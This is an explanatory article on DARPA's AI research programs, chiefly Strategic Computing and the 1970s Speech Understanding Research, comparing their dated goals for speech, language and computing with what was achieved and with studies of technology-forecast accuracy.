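# DARPA's AI program goals compared with what was delivered

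## What is DARPA, and what did it promise about AI in 1983?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the part of the US Department of Defense that funds high-risk research the army, navy and air force are unlikely to take up. President Eisenhower created it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, and it has at times been called ARPA. It began funding artificial intelligence in the early 1960s and was the field's main supporter for the next two decades. Its officials have often written down what they expected machines to do, sometimes by a given year, so readers can compare the promises with the results.

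The most ambitious of these documents is the 1983 plan for Strategic Computing, a program that DARPA ran until 1993 to build machine intelligence and demonstrate it in military applications. The fullest history of the program is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned their work but later withdrew its support, and they never got all the records it had promised. They filled many of the gaps with interviews and papers that former employees had kept in their garages and attics.

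### How DARPA works

In 1981 DARPA had a budget of $576.2 million and a staff of 147. About half the staff were program managers, who pick a problem, find researchers to work on it and decide who gets money. Each had $7.68 million to spend on average, roughly 150 times the budget per head in the Defense Department as a whole.

DARPA contracts out all of its research to other organizations, as Cheney and Van Atta (2019) explain in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*. In the first year of Strategic Computing, the agency signed 39 research contracts: 16 with companies, 15 with universities and 8 with government or private laboratories. Program managers typically stay for three to five years, so whoever sets a ten-year goal has usually left well before it is due.

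A typical program starts with military officers and officials describing a capability they would like to have, and researchers describing what might now be possible. The program manager turns this into projects with technical goals that are aggressive but could be met within a fixed time and budget, and then has to persuade the office director and the director of DARPA. DARPA often provides a little seed money first to test the central idea. It then increases funding in stages and is willing to stop projects that do not perform.

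The stealth aircraft program of the 1970s illustrates the stages. DARPA first paid for small preliminary studies at three aircraft companies, then for three larger study contracts. By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. DARPA's managers wanted to fly a full-scale prototype next, but the director refused to go ahead until the Air Force agreed to back it. The prototype phase began in 1976.

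That case was a success, and Cheney and Van Atta warn that successes are easier to find out about than failures. They also warn that DARPA's practices vary by office and director. Roland and Shiman suggest that the agency may fail in 85 percent of what it attempts. This is a rough guess, but it fits an agency that seeks high-risk, high-payoff projects.

### Heilmeier's questions

In the 1960s the process was much looser. A manager might phone a researcher, and if the two agreed, the written proposal was practically approved before it arrived. This changed in the 1970s. Congress, angry about Vietnam, briefly barred the Defense Department from funding basic research, and officials went on demanding military uses after the ban had lapsed. Then George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer, became director in 1975. He asked six things about any proposal:

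- What are the limits of current practice?
- What is the state of the technology now?
- What is new about the idea?
- How would we measure success?
- What are the milestones (the dated intermediate goals) and the "mid-term" exams?
- How will I know that you are making progress?

Three of the six are about measurement. Heilmeier personally checked that each of the agency's funding orders had concrete deliverables and milestones, and he often concluded that AI projects were too vague to qualify. He said AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". During his two years, the balance in DARPA's computing office went from about 60 percent basic research and 40 percent applied to roughly the reverse.

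DARPA still publishes a version of the list. The current version has eight questions, including who would care if the project succeeded, what the risks are, how much it would cost and how long it would take. It also asks for a final test of the project's success as well as a mid-term one. Heilmeier's immediate successor did not share his attachment to the questions, and directors may not have applied them equally strictly. But the questions established the idea that a DARPA proposal should include a way to test whether the project has succeeded.

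### The plan of 28 October 1983

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) is the plan with which the agency launched the program. Its best-known page is a diagram that people came to call the pyramid. From the bottom up, the layers are:

- **Infrastructure:** computer networks, research machines, design tools and factories that could turn a chip design into a chip quickly.
- **Microelectronics:** chips made of silicon and of gallium arsenide, a faster and more radiation-resistant material.
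- **Architectures:** new kinds of computer, above all machines with many processors working in parallel.
- **Intelligent functions:** vision, speech, natural language and expert systems.
- **Military applications:** an autonomous land vehicle, an assistant for combat pilots and a battle-management system for a naval carrier group.

At the top stood the overall goal, a broad base of machine intelligence technology for national security and economic strength.

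The middle three layers made up the *technology base*, general research that many applications could draw on. Each application was meant to drive research in a particular part of it. The vehicle needed vision, the pilot's assistant needed speech, battle management needed natural language, and all three needed expert systems.

An *expert system* is a program that reasons with if-then rules taken from human specialists. The rules and facts sit in a "knowledge base", separate from the part that draws conclusions, so in principle one could replace the knowledge and keep the rest of the program. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built what many regard as the first expert system in the 1960s, to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. By the mid-1980s, the computer maker Digital Equipment estimated that an expert system for configuring its machines was saving it $40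 million a year. Expert systems were the main reason AI looked ready for use in 1983. But the systems of the day had about 2,000 rules, and DARPA expected naval battle management to need about 20,000.

In DARPA's plans, a *demonstration* is a staged test of a prototype under conditions agreed beforehand. DARPA promised a series of them, each harder than the last. A *transition* is the handover of a research result to a military service or a company that then uses it. To achieve transitions, DARPA planned to share costs with the services, put new technology into their test facilities and train their personnel.

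A successful demonstration can still be far from a usable system. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a report by outside advisers to the Pentagon, includes a table comparing the two. A demonstration might need 100 rules and have a day to answer, while a system on which lives depend might need 10,000 rules and have only one second.

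### Why the plan has dates

Robert Kahn, who had helped design the internet's protocols and had run DARPA's computing office since 1979, came up with the idea for the program. He thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were ready for large advances and that university researchers were short of money. In his first draft, in September 1982, he asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, nearly all of it for general technology. He expected only one or two specific military applications to make much progress in that time.

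Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981, liked the idea but did not think he could sell it. He had come from NASA and the satellite business, and was used to engineering projects with schedules. Members of Congress and their aides had also told him that new money on this scale would need a clear and hard-hitting proposal. Salisbury (2020) makes the stronger claim, in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, that Congress made the funding conditional on concrete objectives and milestones. Roland and Shiman, in a more detailed account, describe only private advice, which Cooper then pressed on Kahn. In both accounts, the pressure for dates came from the need to win funding.

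Kahn and Cooper disagreed about how to plan the research as well as how to sell it. Kahn's favorite comparison was with Lewis and Clark's expedition across the American West, which would have been unnecessary if the explorers could have described in advance what they would find. He expected the research to produce useful applications, but he objected to having to name them and say when they would arrive, because money spent on hitting a fixed target could not follow up unexpected discoveries. Cooper wanted to know how anyone could choose between spending $600 million and $700 million without some measure of what the difference would buy. He expected applications to drive the development of the technology, while Kahn wanted to develop the technology and see what became possible.

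A second draft, in May 1983, partly satisfied Cooper. Kahn named three applications and gave target years for the speed of several kinds of computer. He gave performance levels for the AI functions but no target years.

Cooper was still not satisfied. While Kahn was in the hospital for surgery that autumn, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox, rewrite the document around the applications. The new version still had no timelines, and Conway lacked the expertise to draw them up. Kahn agreed to supply them on condition that nobody's name appeared on the plan. He asked specialists around the country how far their fields could get in five or ten years with appropriate funding, and told them to be ambitious but realistic.

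Most of the specialists who estimated the dates were researchers whom DARPA regularly funded, so they had an interest in the program going ahead. Their estimates also assumed that the funding would arrive.

The finished plan had timelines from 1984 to 1993 for every layer of the pyramid. DARPA cautioned that these would stay open to new opportunities, but the dates for the applications relied on the AI functions, which relied on the new computers. In one case, the planners assigned battle simulations to a parallel computer that DARPA was not due to evaluate until 1986. An application's manager had to either trust that such parts would arrive on time or design around older technology, and the plan gave no guidance on which to do.

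### Selling the program

Cooper's best argument in Congress was competition from Japan, whose government had announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project in 1981 to build intelligent computers. Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and thought its researchers were well behind and taking the wrong approach. Cooper used the threat anyway, "unabashedly" as he later put it. It worked so well that a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee urged DARPA to spend more than it had asked for. President Reagan signed the appropriation in December 1983.

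The Defense Science Board panel endorsed using three applications to drive the research, but its members disagreed about how soon such applications would arrive. Two of them, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that AI was as mature as DARPA believed. Brooks had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Everett had helped build the first computerized air-defense network. Brooks also thought the plan favored glamorous goals over achievable ones. These objections appeared in December 1984, when the program was a year old.

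### The money and the end of the program

DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, but gave yearly figures only for the first three. The actual figures in the last column come from Roland and Shiman.

| Fiscal year | Applications | Technology base | Infrastructure | Program support | Planned total | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 6 | 26 | 16 | 2 | 50 | 49.1 |
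| 1985 | 15 | 50 | 27 | 3 | 95 | 68.2 |
| 1986 | 27 | 83 | 36 | 4 | 150 | 104 |

*Millions of dollars. For 1985 the historians also give 62.9. The 1986 figure leaves out $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing center at Syracuse University.*

Cooper had won the argument over how to present the program, but most of the early money went where Kahn wanted it. Applications were to get 12 percent of the funding in the first year and 18 percent in the third, and their funding was to grow rapidly only in the late 1980s.

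The program also got about a quarter less than planned over these three years. The main reason in 1985 was that DARPA handed its gallium arsenide work and some other projects to the new missile-defense office. In 1986 it was a general cut in military research and a new law to reduce the federal deficit. Annual funding peaked at $132 million in 1988, short of the planned $150 million, and totaled roughly $460 million over the first five years. The shortfall partly excuses late results in work that depended on the new computers, because the computer-architecture program took the deepest cuts.

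The founders, Conway, Cooper and Kahn, all left DARPA in 1985, within about six months of each other, and none left a method for coordinating the parts of the pyramid. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office that year, doubted that general-purpose AI systems were feasible and steered the work toward narrower military uses. Stephen Squires, who ran the computer-architecture program, focused increasingly on raw speed and aimed for a machine that could do a trillion operations per second on scientific problems.

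DARPA's managers drafted a second phase of Strategic Computing in the late 1980s but never released it. According to Salisbury, the program disappeared from annual reports and congressional testimony after 1988, and a government-wide effort in high-performance computing replaced it. The accounts stayed open until 30 June 1993. Roland later obtained them through a freedom-of-information request, and they total $1,000,417,775.68. Congress never asked DARPA to account for what the money had bought.

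## How can a research goal be scored, and how often do technology forecasts come true?

Some of the goals in DARPA's plans ask for much more than others, and a program can reach the easier ones while failing at the harder ones. It helps to separate four kinds of goal:

- **Component target:** a number that one part must reach in the laboratory, such as the speed of a processor or the error rate of a speech recognizer.
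- **Demonstration:** a staged test that a prototype must pass.
- **Working capability:** a complete system that does its job reliably in realistic conditions.
- **Use:** a military service adopts the system and its personnel rely on it.

Component targets are the easiest to check. Roland and Shiman record that in late 1996 Intel and Sandia National Laboratory linked 7,264 processors and reached 1.06 trillion operations per second, just above Stephen Squires's target. That result needs no interpretation, but reaching a speed target does not by itself produce a useful military system.

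The Army's electromagnetic gun, which fires projectiles with a burst of electric current, shows how much the results can differ. *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (Lyons, Chait and Willcox, 2008) reports that a small version of the gun's power supply worked in 1997, as predicted, and that engineers had fired about ten shots at 2.9 kilometers per second. But the next, larger power supply was too big for a combat vehicle, and in 2008 the Army hoped to field the gun by about 2025 if everything went well.

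Strategic Computing had a similar problem with expert systems. DARPA wanted them to run 30,000 rules at 12,000 rules per second, when existing systems ran only 50 to 100 per second. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's history, says that the fast computers arrived but the expert systems did not scale up to use them.

Whether a military adopts a system also depends on things other than technology. Kott and Perconti (2018) point out in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that armies often wait for a military need before they field something new, so a system that no service adopts may still have worked.

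### Hit, partial and miss

Since one program can have all four kinds of goal, each goal needs its own verdict:

- **Hit:** DARPA reached the goal as worded and on time.
- **Partial:** DARPA reached part of the goal, or reached it late.
- **Miss:** DARPA did not reach the goal by the end of the program or its successors.

A goal is scored against its original wording and date, because otherwise a manager could turn a miss into a hit by rewriting the milestone shortly before it was due.

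Judging whether a forecast came true on time requires some tolerance around the predicted date. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, allows 30 percent of the horizon on either side, where the horizon is the number of years between the forecast and the predicted event. A DARPA goal set in 1983 for 1992 has a horizon of nine years, so it counts as on time if it was met within 2.7 years of 1992, between 1989.3 and 1994.7.

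A goal reached early also counts as a hit. An event in 1987 would show that the forecast was too pessimistic, which is an error for a forecaster but good news for a research agency.

The *slip ratio* measures how large a delay was:

slip ratio = years actually taken ÷ years planned

The slip ratio is the number of years a goal took divided by the number of years planned, both counted from when DARPA set the goal. A ratio above 1.3 counts as late. If DARPA set a goal in 1983 for 1992 and reached it in 1994, the ratio would be 11 ÷ 9, or about 1.2, which is still a hit. If it reached the goal in 1998, the ratio would be 15 ÷ 9, or about 1.7, which is late.

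A miss can also have a slip ratio if a company reaches the goal long after DARPA has given up. If nobody has reached the goal, we can calculate only a minimum ratio. For a goal set in 1983 with a 1992 deadline and still unmet in 2026, the minimum would be 43 ÷ 9, or about 4.8. Averaging only the goals that someone reached understates the delays because it omits these cases.

### Forecasts with fixed dates

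The record of technology forecasts gives some idea of what to expect from DARPA's goals, whether or not a goal is strictly a forecast. The study closest to DARPA's dated goals is *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which grew out of work for the Defense Department by the Tauri Group, a consulting firm. The analysts extracted forecasts from published documents and checked whether and when each event had happened. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the sample was 310 verified forecasts and that the firm extended it to 1,055 in 2012.

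Under the 30 percent rule, about 38 to 39 percent of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years were right, compared with 14 percent of those with horizons of 11 years or more.

Fye and colleagues found that, of the nine forecast attributes they examined, only the time horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts from quantitative methods were the most accurate on timing. Experts were best at predicting which events would happen, but Fye and colleagues concluded that they were worse at predicting when. This matters for Strategic Computing because Kahn got his dates by asking specialists for their judgment.

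Most goals in the 1983 plan were due within ten years. If they did as well as the forecasts in this study, about four in ten would be hits. Counting early results as hits would raise the share somewhat, since Fye and colleagues found that forecasts overestimate the time needed as often as they underestimate it.

Mullins, who had worked on that study, later did a follow-up for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. It covers forecasts looking ten or more years ahead, on population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could verify 435 of them. Again, forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and errors were equally likely in either direction. But accuracy did not differ between the long horizons, so the sharp drop in accuracy after ten years may not hold outside technology.

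### Forecasts with looser wording

Kott and Perconti got a much better result for military technology. They collected predictions about 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. After merging similar statements, they had 81 forecasts. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields, making 637 assessments in total.

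The scientists judged success using the *technology readiness level* (TRL), a scale from 1 to 9 for the maturity of a technology. Level 8 means a complete system that has passed its tests, and level 9 requires success in real missions. They counted a forecast as entirely true if the technology had reached level 8 in any country, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit.

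The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about information technologies (sensing, command and control, cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, while forecasts about physical technologies (weapons, vehicles and protection) averaged 0.65, a statistically significant difference. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons that fire at targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50.

These scores measure whether a system exists, which is a lower standard than whether it is used. One forecast was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Kott and Perconti print eight scores for it, and six are full marks, which the forecast could receive even if no army relied on such weapons.

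Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found a similar gap between fields. The study covered 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organization, had described in a 1967 book as very likely by 2000. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades. About 45 percent of all the forecasts were accurate. The share was about 80 percent in computers and communication and less than half in the other fields.

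Albright attributes the high scores for information technology to a trend that forecasters could extend, since computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. That is a reason not to apply those scores to all of DARPA's AI goals, because the planners of 1983 had a trend for computer speed but nothing comparable for how well a machine could understand a scene or plan a battle.

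### Why the results differ so much

The share of correct forecasts runs from 14 percent to 76 percent, depending on the study:

| Study | Horizon | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years | Event within 30 percent of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | Same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | About 20–30 years | System exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
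| Albright | 33 years | Experts rate it as having happened by 2000 | 45% |
| Lyons and colleagues | About 15–30 years | Experts rate it as "about right" | About 25% |

Much of the difference comes from how each study treats dates. One of Kott and Perconti's forecasts, from 1991, was that armies would use drones as scouts by 2020. Lyons and colleagues noted in 2008 that surveillance drones were already commonplace. The forecast counts as a success if 2020 is a deadline, but it would be wrong under the 30 percent rule because drones were common before 2011, the earliest year the rule would allow.

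The two studies' forecast horizons also barely overlap, because Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers. It is therefore misleading to treat 14 percent and 76 percent as conflicting estimates of the same thing.

Kott and Perconti also accepted some very broadly worded predictions. Their list includes "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield" and "Multispectral sensors will be available", and it is hard to see how either could have failed. When a writer had said that a technology was possible given enough progress in some field, they dropped the caveat and recorded a prediction that it would be available. A forecaster could therefore get full credit or full blame for a technology he had only called possible.

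The assessors were all Army employees, and Kott had been a DARPA program manager. They gave their scores by 2018, two years before the forecasts were due. A stricter panel might well have given lower scores, though none of this makes the scores wrong.

Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them, which they call a profound limitation. Lyons and colleagues included such technologies when they asked senior Army scientists to grade STAR21, a large set of forecasts that the National Research Council had published for the Army in 1992. The forecasts were about right on roughly a quarter of the topics, overestimated progress on a quarter, were wrong on a quarter and missed just under a quarter altogether. They underestimated progress on only a handful. The missing topics included the World Wide Web and the spread of handheld GPS receivers. Excluding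 the missing topics would raise the share that was about right to about a third.

The graders gave STAR21 a C both overall and for computer science, AI and robotics. They wrote that expert systems had not progressed as predicted and that neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units, had not taken hold in the Army. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, has since overtaken the older methods in speech recognition and many other fields. A panel a decade later would have graded the neural network forecast more kindly, so a verdict should include the year it was made.

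Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that existing studies of long-range forecasting teach us little, partly because forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Being right half the time is fine for a forecaster who claimed to be 50 percent sure but poor for one who claimed 90 percent. There is usually also no baseline, such as a poll of informed people at the time, to show how hard the forecasts were.

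Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception because they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Muehlhauser takes this as a sign of extreme overconfidence but acknowledges that the passage is ambiguous.

DARPA's goals are easier to score than most of these forecasts because many have a number and a date. But the 1983 plan includes no probabilities. If its planners privately expected to reach 40 percent of their goals, reaching that many would show good judgment, though Congress would have had reason to feel misled.

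### Can the program documents be trusted?

At a meeting of the advisory board for Roland and Shiman's history project, participants in DARPA's Strategic Computing program dismissed one document as "cooked" to suit Congress. The historians asked whether anyone could name a single document from the program that they could take at face value, and nobody could.

Roland and Shiman noticed that the participants had a motive for this answer, since their own memories would carry more weight if the documents were worth less. Their accounts were also selective, as most would not criticize their colleagues on the record. Squires told the historians that the program's leaders had made many mistakes, but that the historians would have to find those mistakes themselves.

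Roland and Shiman checked documents and interviews against each other, looked for points on which participants agreed, and sent drafts to people who had been there. They could not fill every gap. DARPA's computing office lost most of a roomful of records when the agency moved in the early 1990s, because the staff had not packed them.

Even the program's funding is uncertain. Its annual report gives the 1988 allocation as $115 million, but the historians' main account gives $132 million, and the historians could only guess at the reason for the difference. Funds also moved between projects without a full record.

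Unreliable documents are less of a problem for establishing DARPA's goals than for establishing its results. If DARPA told Congress that a machine would do something by 1993, that was the promise, whatever its staff privately believed. The plan is the best evidence of that promise because nobody could adjust the plan afterwards to fit what happened.

A progress report is weaker evidence, because the people writing it usually wanted the next year's funding. A claim of success is more convincing when it comes with a measured score and the test conditions, or when a contractor or military service with different interests confirms it. The verdict should be provisional if the only evidence that DARPA reached a goal is its own word.

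## Did the speech and language programs reach their numerical targets?

In 1971, twelve years before the Strategic Computing plan, DARPA began a five-year program called Speech Understanding Research. One system probably met the program's written specification by the deadline, but DARPA let the program end anyway. When the agency returned to speech and language in the 1980s, it did well at getting machines to recognize words in quiet rooms but much worse at getting them to understand text.

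### The specification

Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he started the program against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Roberts recalled that its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had said it was impossible to make a computer understand human speech.

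Roberts presented his idea to a study group led by Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. One member, Bill Woods of the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), later described what happened, according to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). Woods said Roberts had asked for a system that could recognize 10,000 words from any number of speakers, cope with noisy input and respond immediately, all within three years. After a couple of days, the group told Roberts that this could not be done, but that a more modest system had a good chance of working in five years.

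The group cut the vocabulary to 1,000 words. It also allowed a quiet room, a good microphone and an artificial grammar that limited what people could say. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, and Roberts intended to follow this with another five years. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, BBN, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), the System Development Corporation and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

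One technical reason for limiting the grammar was that sounds were hard to identify reliably on their own. In experiments early in the program, people tried to work out the sounds in a sentence from a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each frequency over time. They made errors about 25 percent of the time, even though they could list several possible sounds when they were unsure. In a second experiment, they used a computer to look up words that fit their partial transcriptions, along with their own sense of which words belonged together. They identified 96 percent of the words, and nearly all the remaining errors were confusions between "a" and "the".

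Woods concluded that the sound alone does not contain enough information to identify the words. A machine would also need some knowledge of which sentences were likely.

### How Harpy searched for a sentence

The most successful system was Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy built at Carnegie Mellon. It stored a map of every sentence it could accept and looked for the one closest to what it had heard. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, explain the method, which had five main steps:

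1. The developers wrote a grammar. In a toy example, a speaker can say "please help" followed by "me" or "us". The speaker can also say "please show", then "me" or "us", then "everything" or "something". This grammar allows six sentences.
2. A program turned the grammar into a network in which every path from start to finish is an allowed sentence. After "please", the only ways forward are "help" and "show".
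3. The program replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations. It also adjusted the joins, because people pronounce words differently when they run them together.
4. When someone spoke, Harpy divided the sound into short segments. It compared each segment with the points in the network that the sentence could have reached by then, and kept a running score for each path.
5. After each segment, Harpy dropped every path whose score was too far behind the best one.

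The last step is known as *beam search*. Harpy ran quickly when one path was clearly ahead, because it kept only a few, and slowed down when many paths had similar scores, because it kept them all. It typically had to examine only about 3 percent of the network.

The network for the official task, retrieving documents in response to spoken requests, had 15,000 points and took 13 hours of computer time to prepare.

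The grammar made the task much easier than the size of the vocabulary suggests. Hearsay-II, a second Carnegie Mellon system, had the same 1,011-word vocabulary, but the grammar allowed an average of 40 words to come next at any point in its test sentences.

This design limited Harpy to sentences that its developers had allowed for, and the network grew very large as the language became more complex. Reddy acknowledged in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* (1977) that the design did not extend easily to vocabularies of over 10,000 words, though he did not think the problem was insurmountable.

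Harpy drew on two earlier systems from the same laboratory. Hearsay-I, first demonstrated in 1972, got 45 percent of words wrong over a wide range of tasks. Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, was more accurate but five to ten times slower. Dragon treated speech as a chain of states with a probability for each step, called a hidden Markov model. Harpy kept Dragon's single network but left out the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

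### Did Harpy meet the target?

KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, includes most of the specification and results:

| | Specification of 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many cooperative speakers of General American | Three men and two women |
| Setting | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
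| Tuning to each speaker | Slight | 20–30 sentences |
| Semantic error | Under 10% | 5% |
| Speed | A few times real time on a computer running 100 million instructions per second | 80 times real time on a computer running 0.35 million |
| Deadline | 1976 | September 1976 |

A *semantic error* is a misunderstanding that would make the system do the wrong thing. Confusing "a" with "the" does not count if the system still retrieves the right documents. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), by the program's steering committee, reports that Harpy got 91 percent of sentences right and made semantic errors in only 5 percent. The remaining sentences, about 4 percent, contained mistakes that did not lead to a wrong response.

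Harpy would have met the speed target on the computer the target assumed, which was almost 300 times faster than the one Carnegie Mellon had. It needed about 28 million instructions for each second of speech, so the faster computer would have processed speech more quickly than people talk. On Carnegie Mellon's computer, a three-second request took four minutes, and each sentence cost about five dollars to process.

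Reddy wrote that Harpy had met the original goals and exceeded some of them. He called the program one of the few cases in AI research where a five-year prediction came true "on time and within budget". He was describing his own group's work, but the published figures support him on vocabulary, error and computing power.

The National Research Council reports that some researchers, including managers at DARPA, thought the program had failed. One reason was that nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start. Five speakers can only loosely be called "many", and people later disagreed about whether 20 to 30 training sentences counted as slight tuning.

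The results for Hearsay-II show how much such details could matter. Reddy reported a semantic error of 16 percent with the simple grammar that Harpy used and 26 percent with a more complex one. Erman and colleagues later reported 9 percent, which would meet the target, but their test had only one speaker and 23 sentences. That error rate amounts to two misunderstood sentences, and a third would have raised it to 13 percent.

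The other contractors did worse. BBN's system understood about half of its test sentences, and SRI's never became fully operational with a large vocabulary.

I would count the 1971 goal as a hit because Harpy met its main numbers on time, but only as a demonstration.

The verdict also depends on the study group setting a more cautious target than Roberts's first version, which called for 10,000 words in three years. Dictation software that had a vocabulary that large and didn't require pauses between words went on sale only in 1997, so the slip ratio under Roberts's version would have been 26 ÷ 3, or almost nine.

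### Why DARPA stopped paying

DARPA never funded the second five years. The program was in trouble even before the disputed tests, which many people link to the lack of funding. At the November 1975 workshop, DARPA's program manager, Major David Carlstrom, told contractors and officials from other agencies that funding was "reaching a very strained point". He expected the program to end in another year and was already asking what others would pay for.

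J.C.R. Licklider, a former head of DARPA's computing office who had served in the study group, thought the program had met its main objectives. In an interview that the National Research Council quotes, he said it ended because it had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". The specification set a different standard, and a system that took four minutes and cost five dollars to process a short request could meet it without looking useful to a military officer.

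The council also quotes the view that the program shows the danger of imposing short-term milestones on an immature field. The evidence is mixed. Carnegie Mellon tried several designs despite the deadline, and Reddy gave much of the credit for Harpy to a series of throwaway systems. But the deadline favored Harpy's compact network over more flexible designs that needed longer to mature.

Speech research continued after DARPA left the field. At a December 1977 conference, whose proceedings NASA published as *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977), a Navy organizer said more than a dozen government agencies were supporting work on voice systems. Total funding from government and industry was rising, though it was moving from basic research toward products. IBM also continued its own research on statistical methods.

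### The speech goals of 1983

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984, as part of Strategic Computing. Its 1983 plan had four speech objectives. Two were for fighter cockpits, because the pilot's assistant was meant to take spoken commands, and two were for calmer settings such as command centers.

| Fiscal year | Objective | Conditions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Words from a 100-word vocabulary, one known speaker | Severe noise, moderate stress | Open |
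| 1988 | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to the speaker | Low noise and stress | Hit |
| 1989 | Connected speech from a 200-word vocabulary, any speaker | Severe noise, high stress | Open |
| 1992 | Sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, any speaker, natural grammar | Moderate noise, low stress | Partial |

The four objectives rely on vocabulary size and include no error rate, so they are less precise than the 1971 specification. In the same year, according to KubeDojo, IBM's speech group wrote that vocabulary size by itself was "practically useless as a measure of difficulty". The group proposed *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of words a recognizer has to choose among at each step. A 10,000-word task with a strict grammar can be easier than a 1,000-word task with no grammar.

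The 1988 goal is the clearest success. That year, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system recognized continuous speech from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. It worked for speakers it had not been trained on, whereas DARPA had asked only for a system that adapted to each speaker. Sphinx used hidden Markov models, the method Baker had tried in Dragon.

The best evidence on the 1992 goal comes from tests that DARPA began that year, in which people read newspaper sentences aloud, with vocabularies of up to 20,000 words. By 1994, the best research systems recognized roughly nine in ten words correctly for new speakers. A two-year delay is within the 30 percent margin for a nine-year goal. But speech read aloud in a quiet room is easier to recognize than natural speech with moderate background noise.

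DARPA also wanted the recognizer to work in real time as part of a system that understood speech. In 1994, *Usable, Real-Time, Interactive Spoken Language Systems*, by Makhoul and Bates, still listed accurate understanding with a vocabulary of up to 10,000 words as a goal of BBN's project. DARPA had therefore met its vocabulary target on time, but not all of the accompanying goals.

The planners expected cockpit noise of up to 115 decibels, acceleration of several g, distortion from the helmet and face mask, and changes in the pilot's voice under the stress of combat. They intended to begin in a simulated cockpit with hardware that was unsuitable for flight. A good score in the simulator would have met the wording of the 1986 goal without showing that the system worked in an aircraft. Only scores measured under the stated noise and stress, rather than in a quiet room, could show whether the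 two cockpit goals were met.

### The language goals of 1983

The natural-language goals were about understanding what words mean, whether someone speaks or types them. They ranged from a simple interface to an assistant that could read reports and help plan a battle:

| Fiscal year | Objective | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Interface with some understanding of commands, data and questions | Hit |
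| 1988 | Understanding of paragraph-length intelligence reports in one subject | Partial |
| 1990 | Planning assistant that holds a conversation about a task | Partial |
| 1993 | System for several users that understands streams of text and supports planning | Miss |

The plan also included a text processor that would classify messages, identify and store the key events, and retrieve relevant information with at least 95 percent accuracy.

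BBN's IRUS system met the first goal, which was modest. IRUS let people question a database by typing in ordinary English, and DARPA used it in its battle-management work for the Pacific Fleet. Some accounts mistakenly treat IRUS as a speech system, but BBN's speech recognizer was a separate system called Byblos. The size of the IRUS vocabulary is therefore not evidence that DARPA was close to its speech goals.

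The Message Understanding Conferences, which ran from 1987 to 1998 with DARPA's support, are the best test of the text goals. The organizers gave every team the same naval messages or news stories, and each team's program had to fill in a form with details of the events. For a terrorist attack, these might include the date, place, attackers and victims. Graders compared the forms with answers that people had prepared.

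By the mid-1990s, the best programs scored above 90 percent at finding the names of people, places and organizations. On whole events, the best combined scores for completeness and correctness were mostly between 50 and 60 percent. DARPA had asked for programs that could identify key events, so they clearly missed the 95 percent target. The 1988 goal counts as partly met because the programs could do part of the job in a narrow subject.

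DARPA also partly met its conversation goal. In the early 1990s, several DARPA-funded groups built systems that answered questions about airline flights and could use earlier questions to interpret later ones. However, looking up flights is much simpler than helping a commander plan an operation.

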